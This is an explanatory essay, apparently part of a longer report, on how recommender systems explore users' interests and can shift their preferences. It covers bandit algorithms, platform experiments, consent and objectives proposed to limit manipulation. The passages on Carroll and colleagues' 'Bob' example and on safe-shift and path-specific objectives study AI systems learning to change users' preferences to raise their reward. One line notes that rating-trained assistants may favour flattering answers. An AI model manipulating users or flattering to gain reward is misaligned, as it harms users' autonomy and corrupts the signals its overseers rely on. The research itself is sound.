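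Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences describes people who, without noticing it, stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Their contentment is therefore weak evidence that they have enough. Elster distinguished this from learning. He suggested that if the lost option comes back, someone who has merely adapted will tend to return to the old preference, while someone who has learned from experience will not.

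A company could run this test on Nadia by putting celebrity videos back at the top of her feed for a month. If she happily went back to watching them, her preference for news was probably an adjustment to what the feed offered. If she scrolled past them to find the news, it is more likely that she had discovered something she likes. Neither result would be conclusive, because six months is long enough to form a habit, and she might keep choosing news out of habit even when the videos are available again.

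Economists face a more general version of this problem. *Endogenous preferences*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, considers whether anyone can judge welfare at all if people's preferences are unstable and adapt to their circumstances. It examines proposals by Viktor Vanberg and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who both approach the question through institutions. For feeds, an institutional approach might mean asking which procedures for changing their tastes people would accept, instead of trying to decide whether Nadia's new taste is better than her old one.

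Some changes go deeper than adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned any other way and also changes their core preferences or life goals. Falling in love and becoming a parent are examples. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) observes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have. They could not have had that preference before the birth.

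For decisions like these, Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the standard gives no unique answer, because people may be happy with their choice either way. This differs from the fox's case because the fox is fooling himself, whereas the parent and the contentedly childless person may both be right about their own lives. If Nadia had gone on watching celebrities, she might have been just as pleased with her evenings by June, so the company couldn't use her satisfaction to decide which outcome was better for her. Second-order desires don't resolve this, since the earlier and later self may differ in those as well. Formal models of preference change face the same question of whose preferences to count. Paul and Sunstein think that direct measures of welfare might help decide between the outcomes, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different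 lives can be compared.

Six months of news videos changes most people less than parenthood does. Their core preferences stay the same, so they can fairly say which viewing habit suits them better. The indeterminacy becomes a serious problem for recommenders only when the change spreads to other parts of a person's life, for example if Nadia joins a political party, falls out with her sister over it and changes career. No single recommendation would have caused all of this, so there may be no moment at which anyone could have asked her to decide.

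### Changing the facts of the case

Different versions of the story separate the tests more clearly.

| Version | Does she endorse her taste? | Does she have enough options? | Is the influence in the open? | Is she better off by her own judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Yes, in June | Yes | No | Yes in June, unknown in January |
| A notice explains the change and the reason for it | Yes, in June | Yes | Yes | Yes in June, unknown in January |
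| In January she asks for more news | Yes, throughout | Yes | Yes, if the app does only what she asked | Yes, in both months |
| A notice, but no celebrity videos and no good rival app | Yes, in June | Doubtful | Yes | Yes in June, but perhaps like the fox |
| The original, run by a charity | Yes, in June | Yes | No | Yes in June, unknown in January |

Disclosure changes only one column, and only if the notice is specific. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that the healthier food is in the most prominent places because many customers want to eat well and find it hard. Such a sign may remove the manipulation, especially if people can eat elsewhere. It may also weaken the nudge, since Luc Bovens writes that the psychological mechanisms behind many nudges "work best in the dark". This can make it hard for a designer to be both honest and effective. It also provides a test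 of whether a nudge depends on concealment. If the company would expect its plan for Nadia to fail once she knew about it, it was probably relying on her not knowing.

A vague notice does much less than an explicit one to justify steering people's choices. Yeung compares two notices Facebook could give its users: that an algorithm arranges their feed to help the company succeed, or that it favours the candidates Facebook prefers. Only the second might authorise political steering, because someone who read it and kept using Facebook could count as giving what Yeung calls "second order consent", meaning consent to a method that will keep things from them. But hardly anyone reads such notices. Yeung cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year.

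The change that helps most is asking Nadia in January whether she would like to care more about the news. If she says yes, the divorce settlement and the film strike become steps in a plan of her own, rather like a beginner's running programme. Her permission doesn't extend to favouring outlets that pay the company, and it can lapse, because she may have had enough by April.

Accepting the terms of service does not amount to informed consent. Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the emotions in posts spread to readers, and said that the users had given informed consent by accepting its terms. Yeung points out that the users could not reasonably have expected the experiment, and that Facebook had probably not thought of it when it wrote the terms.

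Being able to leave easily keeps Nadia's options adequate. It also makes her approval in June better evidence, because someone who could easily have left and didn't is less likely to be just resigned to her situation. But being able to leave helps little if she doesn't know she is being steered. In the original story, she could delete the app at any time, but the steering was still hidden from her.

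None of the columns would change if a charity ran the app, but many people would feel differently about it. Yeung distinguishes two complaints about nudging, that the people doing it have bad motives and that their methods deceive. A charity that steers Nadia in secret avoids only the first complaint. Profit may matter mostly because it helps predict what the app's operator would have done if the app had harmed her. Suppose the news had made Nadia anxious and kept her awake, but she had kept watching and revenue had kept rising. A charity that cared about her might have stopped. A company that trained its model on revenue would have had no signal to stop, so its good result with Nadia was partly luck.

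The tests agree only when Nadia asks for the change, knows what the app is doing and can easily go back. That is not much to require of a video app, and a single on-screen question in January would have met most of that requirement. The drawback, which Brown sees in user control more generally, is that people ask for what they already know they like. Ellie House would probably never have requested a sapphic playlist, and Nadia, if asked, might well have said that she was fine with celebrities.

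## Exploration and exploitation in recommendation

A recommender has to show people some things they would never think to ask for in order to learn whether they would enjoy them. Exploration means showing items whose value to the user is uncertain, either to learn about those items or to widen the user's interests. Exploitation means showing the items the system currently predicts will score highest. Every recommender has to divide its slots between the two, even if exploration gets none.

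### How early guesses harden

A recommender gets feedback only on what it shows. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on the YouTube Music home page, where the ranking model trains continuously on the past four weeks of what listeners saw and how they responded. Listeners play some of the high-ranking songs they see, and the next version of the model learns from those plays. Songs that rank low produce no data that could correct their low scores. Even a new release by a favourite artist can rank below older songs because it has no plays yet and they have many. Su and colleagues describe the same loop from the user's side, with the system and the user reinforcing each other's choices and the range of content narrowing.

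Suppose an app has shown a user 100 football videos and 4 chess videos, and he clicked on 30 of the football videos and one of the chess videos. The observed click rates are 0.30 and 0.25. A greedy system, which always shows the topic with the higher observed rate, keeps showing football. But four videos are very little evidence. If his true click rate for chess were 0.40, there would still be a 48% chance that he clicked on at most one of the four. The system would then never show him a fifth chess video, so its estimate for chess would stay at 0.25. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), greedy choice generally fails because the best option can do badly on its first try and never be tried again.

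A real recommender would also use the clicks of similar users, so it would have more data about chess than four videos provide. Those clicks help less if his tastes are unusual.

### Bandit algorithms

Mathematicians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the original motivation was to design medical trials that would yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

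The usual measure of success is regret, the reward a system loses by not choosing the best option every time:

regret after T showings = T × μ* − expected number of clicks

Here μ* is the click rate of the best topic. If the true rates are 0.40 for chess and 0.30 for football, a greedy system that keeps showing football loses an average of 0.10 clicks per showing, or about 1,000 clicks after 10,000 showings. With a good algorithm, regret grows much more slowly than the number of showings.

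The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy, which picks a topic at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the current leader. If ε is 0.1 and there are two topics, chess gets 5% of the showings, which is enough to correct a bad start. The drawback is that the random picks include hopeless topics as often as promising ones, and with a fixed ε this continues however much the system has learned.

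The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a bonus to each topic's observed rate. The bonus is larger for topics the system has shown less often. In a common version,

score = observed click rate + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the system has shown the topic, t is the total number of showings and ln is the natural logarithm. With t = 104, football scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and chess scores 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77, so the system shows chess. (The score is not a probability, so it can exceed 1.) The bonus for chess shrinks with every chess video. Even so, if the user keeps clicking on one in four, this version will show him about 70 chess videos in a row before it returns to football.

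Thompson sampling is a gentler method from a 1933 paper that *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls the first on multi-armed bandits. The system keeps a range of plausible values for each topic's click rate, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the topic with the higher draw. After 100 showings, the range for football is narrow, while the range for chess runs from about 0.05 to 0.7. If the system started with no information about either rate, chess gets the higher draw about 52% of the time.

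*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) uses these algorithms as baselines and gives the rates at which their regret grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, worst-case regret after T showings is T^(2/3) for a well-tuned epsilon-greedy and √T for UCB and Thompson sampling. For a million showings, that means 10,000 for epsilon-greedy and 1,000 for the other two. Su and colleagues caution that such proofs may not apply to real platforms, where feedback is noisy and arrives late.

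The definition of regret affects diversity because it counts every showing of the second-best topic as a loss. If the true click rates are 0.30 for football and 0.25 for chess, the feed with the least regret shows only football, even though the user would click on a quarter of the chess videos. A bandit algorithm explores to identify the topic with the highest click rate and then settle on it.

### New items and new interests

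A recommender can explore to learn about items or about people. A music app that plays a new song to a few thousand listeners to see how it does is exploring an item. If it plays folk music to a jazz fan to see whether she likes folk, it is exploring her interests, and the song doesn't have to be new.

Ranganathan and colleagues found that a method designed for one purpose may do nothing for the other. They tested several changes to YouTube Music's home page, each for two weeks on millions of daily visitors. One change raised the scores of recent releases. Another raised the scores of items whose predicted click rate was uncertain, much as UCB does. A third corrected for the advantage that songs get from appearing near the top of the screen.

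| Change | Engagement with day-old releases | Engagement with music new to the listener | Variety of artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost for recent releases | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Boost for uncertain items | +7.75% | No clear change | −0.95% |
| Correction for screen position | No clear change | +4.70% | +0.79% |

The boost for uncertain items mostly helped new releases, because they have the least history. It did nothing to introduce listeners to older music they had never heard, and it slightly reduced the variety of artists. The correction for screen position did introduce listeners to unfamiliar music, but it lowered engagement with releases from the past week by 3.39%. The boost may not account for all of the 7.75% gain. When the researchers trained the model to estimate its uncertainty but did not use the estimates in the ranking, engagement with day-old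 releases still rose by 5.32%, which they cannot fully explain.

With the boost for recent releases, listeners saw many more new songs for the first few days, but they didn't click on enough of them. Other parts of the system responded by pushing the unclicked songs back down, which ended the effect. If a company adds a rule for novelty at the end of the process, the rest of the system may therefore undo it.

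When a recommender explores a user's interests, the kind of novelty seems to matter more than the amount. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested two methods on a large platform. One made the recommender's choices more random, and the other gave it extra reward whenever a user responded well to an item from a topic absent from their recent history. In tests on past data, both methods increased the variety of recommendations about equally, from 0.78 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means that no two items share a topic. But the share of recommendations that were both surprising and welcome fell from 3.7% to 3.3% with added randomness, and rose to 4.4% with the extra reward. In live tests, only the extra reward increased the platform's measure of how much people enjoyed using it.

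### Measuring the benefit

Companies usually judge a change by an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a group that has the old one. Su and colleagues explain why these tests fail to measure much of the value of exploration. Both groups choose from the same stock of videos, so if people in the test group help the system discover a good new video, the system can then recommend it to the comparison group too, and the benefit no longer shows up as a difference between the groups. The downside of exploration still shows up, because only the test group has to sit through the videos that turn out to be bad.

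Their solution, published in 2024, was to split the videos along with the users, so that each group saw only its own share. In one group, the system reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had collected enough positive responses, it had to compete without this help. Over three months, the number of videos that collected more than 10,000 further positive responses was 48% higher with exploration, and the number with more than 10 million was 54% higher. The gap widened over time because creators in the exploration group made more videos that succeeded.

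A larger stock of successful videos is good for creators, but users might not notice it. To test the effect on users, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from each person in a test group for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, which the platform estimates from predicted survey answers, fell. The drop was larger when more videos were hidden, and it grew over the four weeks. Su and colleagues infer that increasing the stock would make users more satisfied, though they accept that the benefit may level off. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because losing a random share of all videos, including favourites, may affect users differently from gaining some new ones.

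A separate six-week test added a form of Thompson sampling to the live ranking. Satisfaction rose, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, which is half a topic for someone who follows 40. The method helped new videos far less than reserved slots had. The number of videos with more than 100 positive responses within a week rose by 5%, compared with 119% for reserved slots.

Facebook ran a test that measured the drawbacks and benefits of exploration separately. Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, divided users of Facebook Watch, a video service, into four groups for four weeks. Some users saw videos from unfamiliar creators, which made up about 6% of what appeared on their screens, and others saw none. Within each of these sets, some users had their videos ranked by a model trained on people's responses to the unfamiliar creators' videos, and others by a model without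 that training. The table compares the other three groups with the group that had neither the unfamiliar creators' videos nor the model trained on responses to them. A "strong connection" means a user engaged repeatedly with the same creator within a set period.

| Saw exploratory videos | Model learned from exploration | Engagement | Strong connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
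| No | Yes | +0.28% | No clear change |
| Yes | Yes | No clear change | +3.50% |

Exploration slightly reduced engagement, but using the data it produced made people engage slightly more, including those who had not been part of the exploration. For users who experienced both, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and these users formed more lasting attachments to creators.

### When people tire of novelty

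The right amount of unfamiliar material is harder to establish. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point at which more novelty stops helping, using film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm. They sorted lists from four standard recommenders by variety and checked how often a list contained the item the user chose next. With one recommender on the music data, this hit rate fell steadily as variety increased, while with another it rose and then levelled off. Users with short histories reached the turning point earliest.

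Newcomers plausibly have less patience with odd suggestions. Someone who gets five on their first day may conclude that the app is no good, while a user of ten years would ignore them. But this study is weak evidence, because the people in the records never saw the recommended lists. A list of unfamiliar songs will usually have little overlap with what a person played without seeing it, even if they would have loved half the songs. Ayiku and colleagues also place a user's limit at the first increase in variety that brings no gain. For someone with only a few recorded choices, chance alone will often produce an early increase with no gain. Testing the idea properly would require a live experiment that gave similar people different amounts of novelty.

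### The diversity paradox

Recommendations can increase the variety of what each person consumes while concentrating overall consumption on a few products, an effect researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose ten shoppers each buy a different brand of tea, and all ten then add the same biscuits because a system recommended them. Each basket now holds two products, but the best-selling product's share of items sold has risen from 10% to 50%. A system that explores one user at a time can have this effect if it introduces everyone to the same new product.

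Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. They tried eight recommenders and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. They measured concentration by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when people never followed the recommendations to 0.95 when they always did. When people followed recommendations 80% of the time rather than 20%, sales of coffee, the best-selling product, were 36% higher and sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower.

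The size of the effect depended on the recommender and the market. Concentration changed little on Last.fm, and a simple recommender that suggests items similar to past choices even led listeners to niche artists.

At the end of the two years, people who had followed more recommendations often had more varied habits than people who had followed fewer, especially in music. But everyone's habits became less varied over that period, however often they followed recommendations, and a comparison between users at a single moment would miss this decline.

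It is less clear that recommenders caused this decline. It occurred no matter how often the simulated people followed recommendations, including when they followed none. When they choose for themselves, 80% of the items they consider are either generally popular or things they have had before. That assumption alone might narrow their habits.

### Testing people who have not agreed to it

The companies and researchers behind these experiments mostly justify exploration by what users do later. Chen and colleagues judged it partly by return visits, and Facebook's researchers valued strong connections to creators because they are associated with higher future engagement. Exploration judged this way therefore has the same weaknesses as engagement does as a measure of value. A system that explores efficiently for clicks will find videos a person would be glad to have discovered, but it will find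 videos he can't resist just as readily.

Exploration is also temporary. The platform that Su and colleagues studied stops helping a video once it has enough positive responses, and Facebook's system stops testing a creator on a user once the creator counts as "connected" or "expired". Once the football fan's app has enough data to establish that he clicks on only a quarter of chess videos, there is no further reason to show him any. A feed meant to keep showing several political positions would therefore need diversity as a separate goal.

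Users seldom know that a recommender is experimenting on them. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) reports a month-long test in 2021 on 516,201 users of an Asian video platform, none of whom knew which version they had. In *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a study of automated responses to abuse on live social networks, the networks gave permission on their users' behalf. The researchers did not ask users for consent because building a consent process would have taken a lot of engineering, people who know they are in a study may behave differently, and those who agree may be unlike those who refuse. These reasons concern the convenience and quality of the research, and none shows that users would have agreed. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* contrasts social media with medicine, where the Nuremberg Code and the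 Belmont Report led to rules for experiments on people.

The risk of experimenting on users depends on where a system is used and what it tries out. On a video app, the usual harm is a dull video, so the comparison with medicine can seem overblown. Radio stations also test new singles on listeners without their consent, and nobody objects. Trying out a new comedian is harmless to almost everyone, but an untested dieting video could hurt someone with an eating disorder. Bird, Barocas and colleagues also point out in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that systems which experiment on their own are spreading to transport and healthcare, where a bad guess can do more harm.

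It also matters who benefits from exploration. A user who sits through dull videos while an app explores her interests later gets a better feed, but when the app explores new items, the benefit goes mostly to other people. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. It also proves that groups can harm each other in this way. In one example, a minority loses more and more over time when a standard algorithm learns from the whole population, but would lose only a fixed amount if the algorithm learned from the minority alone. In a slight variation, the minority benefits from the majority's presence, and no algorithm can get the better result in every case.

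Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, consider a recommender that owes each user the loyalty a lawyer owes a client. It would always have to recommend whatever currently looked best for that user, and this greedy policy would rarely learn anything. They propose a weaker requirement, that the expected value of a recommendation never be lower than what the user would have got without the system.

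Suppose an app promises that its recommendations will be worth at least as much, on average, as a driver's usual route. The usual route is known to be worth 8 points, and two untried routes are worth 10 and 5 on average. The app may recommend the 10-point route, but it may try the 5-point route only as part of a lottery. For example, it could give the driver a 60% chance of the 10-point route and a 40% chance of the 5-point route, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. This keeps the promise before the draw, but a driver who draws the 5-point route can still expect a worse trip than usual. If the usual route were worth 12, the promise would also prevent the app from ever trying the others, even if one of them would have turned out to be worth 20.

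Deliberate exploration may sometimes be unnecessary. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if users and items vary enough, a greedy system does almost as well as any other, because serving different people already produces varied data. Under the same conditions, the harm to minorities nearly vanishes. Their proof assumes a particular kind of random variation, but they note that greedy systems often work well in practice too. A platform that wants to experiment on its users should at least check whether it would learn enough without experimenting.

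Still, a feed that never explores would limit people's freedom to choose. It might keep showing the man in the example football because he once skipped three chess videos, and he would have no way of knowing. He could search for chess only if he thought of it. Exploration therefore supports autonomy somewhat by showing people options they would otherwise miss. But it doesn't help them understand why they are seeing an item, and their clicks don't reveal whether they endorse the interest that develops. A label such as "we're not sure you'll like this" would help them understand why an item appears, but it might also change how they respond, which is one reason researchers give for not telling people about exploration.

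Basic bandit algorithms assume that each user has a fixed but unknown click rate. But recommendations can also change users' tastes. Someone shown 70 chess videos in a row might develop a lasting interest in chess or a lasting dislike of it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) tries to separate what a system learns about its users from what the users themselves learn. In this field experiment, a temporary campaign acted as forced exploration, and people's feeds were still different after it ended. For instance, the share of celebrity content rose by 1% to 2% in relative terms among users who had previously received a moderate amount. The study attributes this mainly to the system updating its estimates of users' preferences, because persuasion or novelty should have produced brief effects limited to the campaign's content. The two kinds of learning are much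 harder to tell apart for a single user, whose clicks would look the same whether the taste was new or the system had only just detected it.

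## How systems change preferences, and objectives meant to limit it

A video app can get more clicks by finding chess videos for people who like chess, or by getting more of its users to like whatever it has most of. Clicks alone don't show which has happened. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) adds a third possibility, that the system has taught its users to behave in ways that raise its score.

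A system gains the most reward from changing people's preferences when it is trained to maximize reward over the long run. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning for this, in which a system tries out sequences of actions and learns to repeat the kinds that brought the largest total reward. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the videos in a varied feed. If the app shows her only true-crime videos instead, she clicks on just two of the first ten, but she develops a taste for them and clicks on half of the rest. The two feeds get the same number of clicks over the first 15 videos, but after 100, the varied feed has 30 clicks and the true-crime feed has 47.

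Training will favour true crime here if it counts the next hundred clicks, but avoid it if it counts only the next one. Users who happened to get true crime early on clicked more later, so training reinforced the recommendations that came before those clicks. This can happen without any engineer intending it, and the software needs no concept of a user's tastes.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

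Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of a system that acts over time has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function that scores each step. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a variable, θ, which represents the person's preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge what the system does. The system's actions can change θ. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so one action can have several scores, and the model does not specify which score to use.

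In the main example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, but if the system then does nothing, he goes back to how he was before.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score under Bob's original preferences | −100 | 10 |
| Score as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

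Recommenders trained on clicks score each step by the preferences the user has at that step. The first conspiracy theory therefore scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over a horizon of H steps (the number of steps whose reward counts in training), the totals are:

always influence: −100 + 100(H − 1)

never influence: 10H

Over two steps, influencing Bob yields a reward of 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, influencing him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, and the gap keeps growing with more steps. So converting Bob is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps, even though he initially hated the idea.

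If −100 understates Bob's dislike, the first loss can be raised to −10,000, but influencing him still yields more total reward once the horizon reaches 113 steps. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob may raise his score to block the change, the converted Bob may raise his to secure it, and this can continue indefinitely. They also prove that, for a person who can change once and not change back, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile if the best average reward after it is higher than the best average without it.

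One remedy is to record Bob's preferences at the start and score everything by those, but this can lock him into them. If he starts as his original self, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep feeding him theories and pull him back if he begins to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again every few months may not help, since a locked-in Bob will report the same ones.

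Scoring a system by a user's initial preferences does not guarantee that those preferences will last. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant trained on that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and every step scores −10 by his new preferences.

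### What the horizon fixes

If a long horizon makes it worthwhile for a system to change a user's preferences, designers could shorten the horizon. During training, a system with a three-step horizon cannot learn any form of influence that takes four steps. Influence that lowers the system's reward at first also has no time to make up the loss.

But a system with a short horizon can also miss later harms. Suppose a clickbait headline earns 3 points now but disappoints the reader, so that every later item earns only 1, while a sound article earns 2 points every time. A system that looks one item ahead picks the clickbait. Over ten items, opening with clickbait earns 12 points and showing only sound articles earns 20, so a system with the longer horizon avoids clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Facebook's two-year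 test of ranking without some of its quality terms also suggests that short horizons can miss later harms.

So no single horizon prevents every kind of influence. A longer horizon corrects influence that users come to resent, because their resentment lowers the reward, but not influence that leaves them content, as in Bob's case.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences score each step.

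| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Result for Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones he has at that step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The ones he has at the end | Converts him, even over a single step | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The ones he had at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he began as one | Locks preferences in |
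| Natural shifts reward | The ones he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Forbids welcome changes as well |
| Myopic reward | The ones he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he is one | Permits clickbait |
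| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | The designer may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

One good reason to use final reward is that people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. AI assistants are usually trained in a similar way, with people comparing finished answers. By the time they rate an answer, it has already influenced them, so a flattering or confident answer can get a higher rating than a better one.

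The natural shifts objective was meant to avoid lock-in by letting Bob's preferences develop as they would have anyway. It fails for Derek because, without the assistant, he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, and the preferences he would have had then favour pushing him. Someone who thinks a great ambition is worth some misery may side with the younger Derek and not call this a failure, and Carroll and colleagues accept that readers may dispute their verdicts.

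ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system. Among the allowed policies, it picks one for which no other would be better for some versions without being worse for others. An app could repair Bob's broken playlist, which both Bobs would welcome, but it could not show him anything they disagree about.

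In the last example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100, and when energised, she scores it at 100. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no objective based only on these numbers can do both. A designer needs information that the model leaves out, such as whether Diana installed the trainer because she wanted it to push her to exercise.

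### Safe shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing how a recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. The method trains a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. From someone's history, the model estimates their current tastes and predicts their choice from the next list of recommendations. It then adds that choice to the history and repeats the process, simulating a user on whom a company can test a new recommender.

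The company then needs something to compare the results with. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes in taste. They name a few changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat distance from these as a warning. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, their stand-in for having no recommender. They measure the distance like this:

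distance = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ represents her tastes at that step under the new recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents the tastes she would have had under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of tastes gives its value to someone with those tastes, E is the average over possible outcomes, and Σₜ adds up the steps. If today's video is worth 8 to her now but would have been worth 3 if a random feed had shaped her tastes, that step adds 5.

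Training then subtracts the distances from engagement. After rescaling, this amounts to maximising

value by current tastes + ν₁ × value by initial tastes + ν₂ × value by random-feed tastes

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The penalty ignores changes in taste as such. A user's tastes could change a great deal without any penalty, provided that she would have valued the same videos just as highly before.

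Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. They represented tastes as angles and made users more predictable in certain regions, so that a system would gain by moving them there. The table gives each recommender's total over a session, with ν₁ and ν₂ equal to 1 where there is a penalty.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
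| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, long-run training produced the most engagement, but users were watching content that would have had no value to them under their original preferences. Training that looked one step ahead shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented these shifts but cut the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company might disagree.

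Those figures also depend on the designers knowing exactly how users' tastes change. When the researchers had to learn this from past records, the method still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But its estimate of the combined score was nearly right for the penalised recommender (15.15 against a true 15.52) and far too high for the unpenalised one (7.17 against 3.36), which was the more important one to catch.

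### Removing the reward for changing people

A different approach lets preferences change but stops the system from gaining from the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call preferences "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify which ones are desirable and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them.

They illustrate the path-specific objective with a software agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes. The path-specific objective values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

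For a recommender, the same idea gives:

value of showing item a = expected clicks if the system shows a, but the user's preferences develop as they would have under a default action

The default might be a random recommender, an assumed natural drift, or preferences frozen as they are today. In the true-crime example, the app would have to score later videos as if the user had never acquired the taste, so the ten early videos would count only as a loss.

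Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in preferences with almost no loss of accuracy, but didn't stop the drift entirely. This is because an accurate recommender shows football fans a lot of football, which makes them keener on it, whether or not the system is rewarded for that change. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

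Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by influencing them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they note that if the content that most interests people with a certain worldview also radicalises them, a system that simply showed them what interests them would radicalise them by accident. In practice, designers also need a simulation or further assumptions, because experiments alone cannot measure the effects the method relies on beyond a single step.

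### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin object that both methods overlook changes people welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A cooking app with a safe-shifts penalty would tend to leave that taste unchanged. Ashton and Franklin argue that any solution has to learn meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, including second-order desires.

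People can have second-order desires about what they already like, wishes about their future tastes, as in the mushroom example, and views about how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to learn to like opera from a course, but not from a feed that has been influencing them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses people's views about how their tastes change to help separate permissible change from manipulation.

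Brown recalls Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that working out people's preferences takes "introspection and discussion" as well as observed choices, so a recommender would have to ask users about theirs. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change the user and get her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn people what they are about to see. It could also show her what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right.

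They admit that a system could get around the proposal by first changing someone's meta-preferences and then obtaining sincere consent. They expect them to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how hard meta-preferences would be to change. The proposal is also untested, and it assumes that a recommender can predict how one film will affect one person. Asking Diana once whether she wants to be nudged is much more feasible.

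### Guided users, wary users and influence budgets

Some researchers are building recommenders that change preferences on purpose. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes methods that lead users smoothly towards target items or topics while keeping them satisfied, much as Nadia's app led her from celebrities to the news. It lists benefits that include escaping filter bubbles and placing advertisements effectively. It also notes that most earlier work does not clearly specify how the targets are chosen. Its own targets serve fairness between items, which mainly concerns the people who supply those items.

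Users may be able to defend themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a person whose opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Leaving out the influence of friends, which their full model includes, the opinion after a click is:

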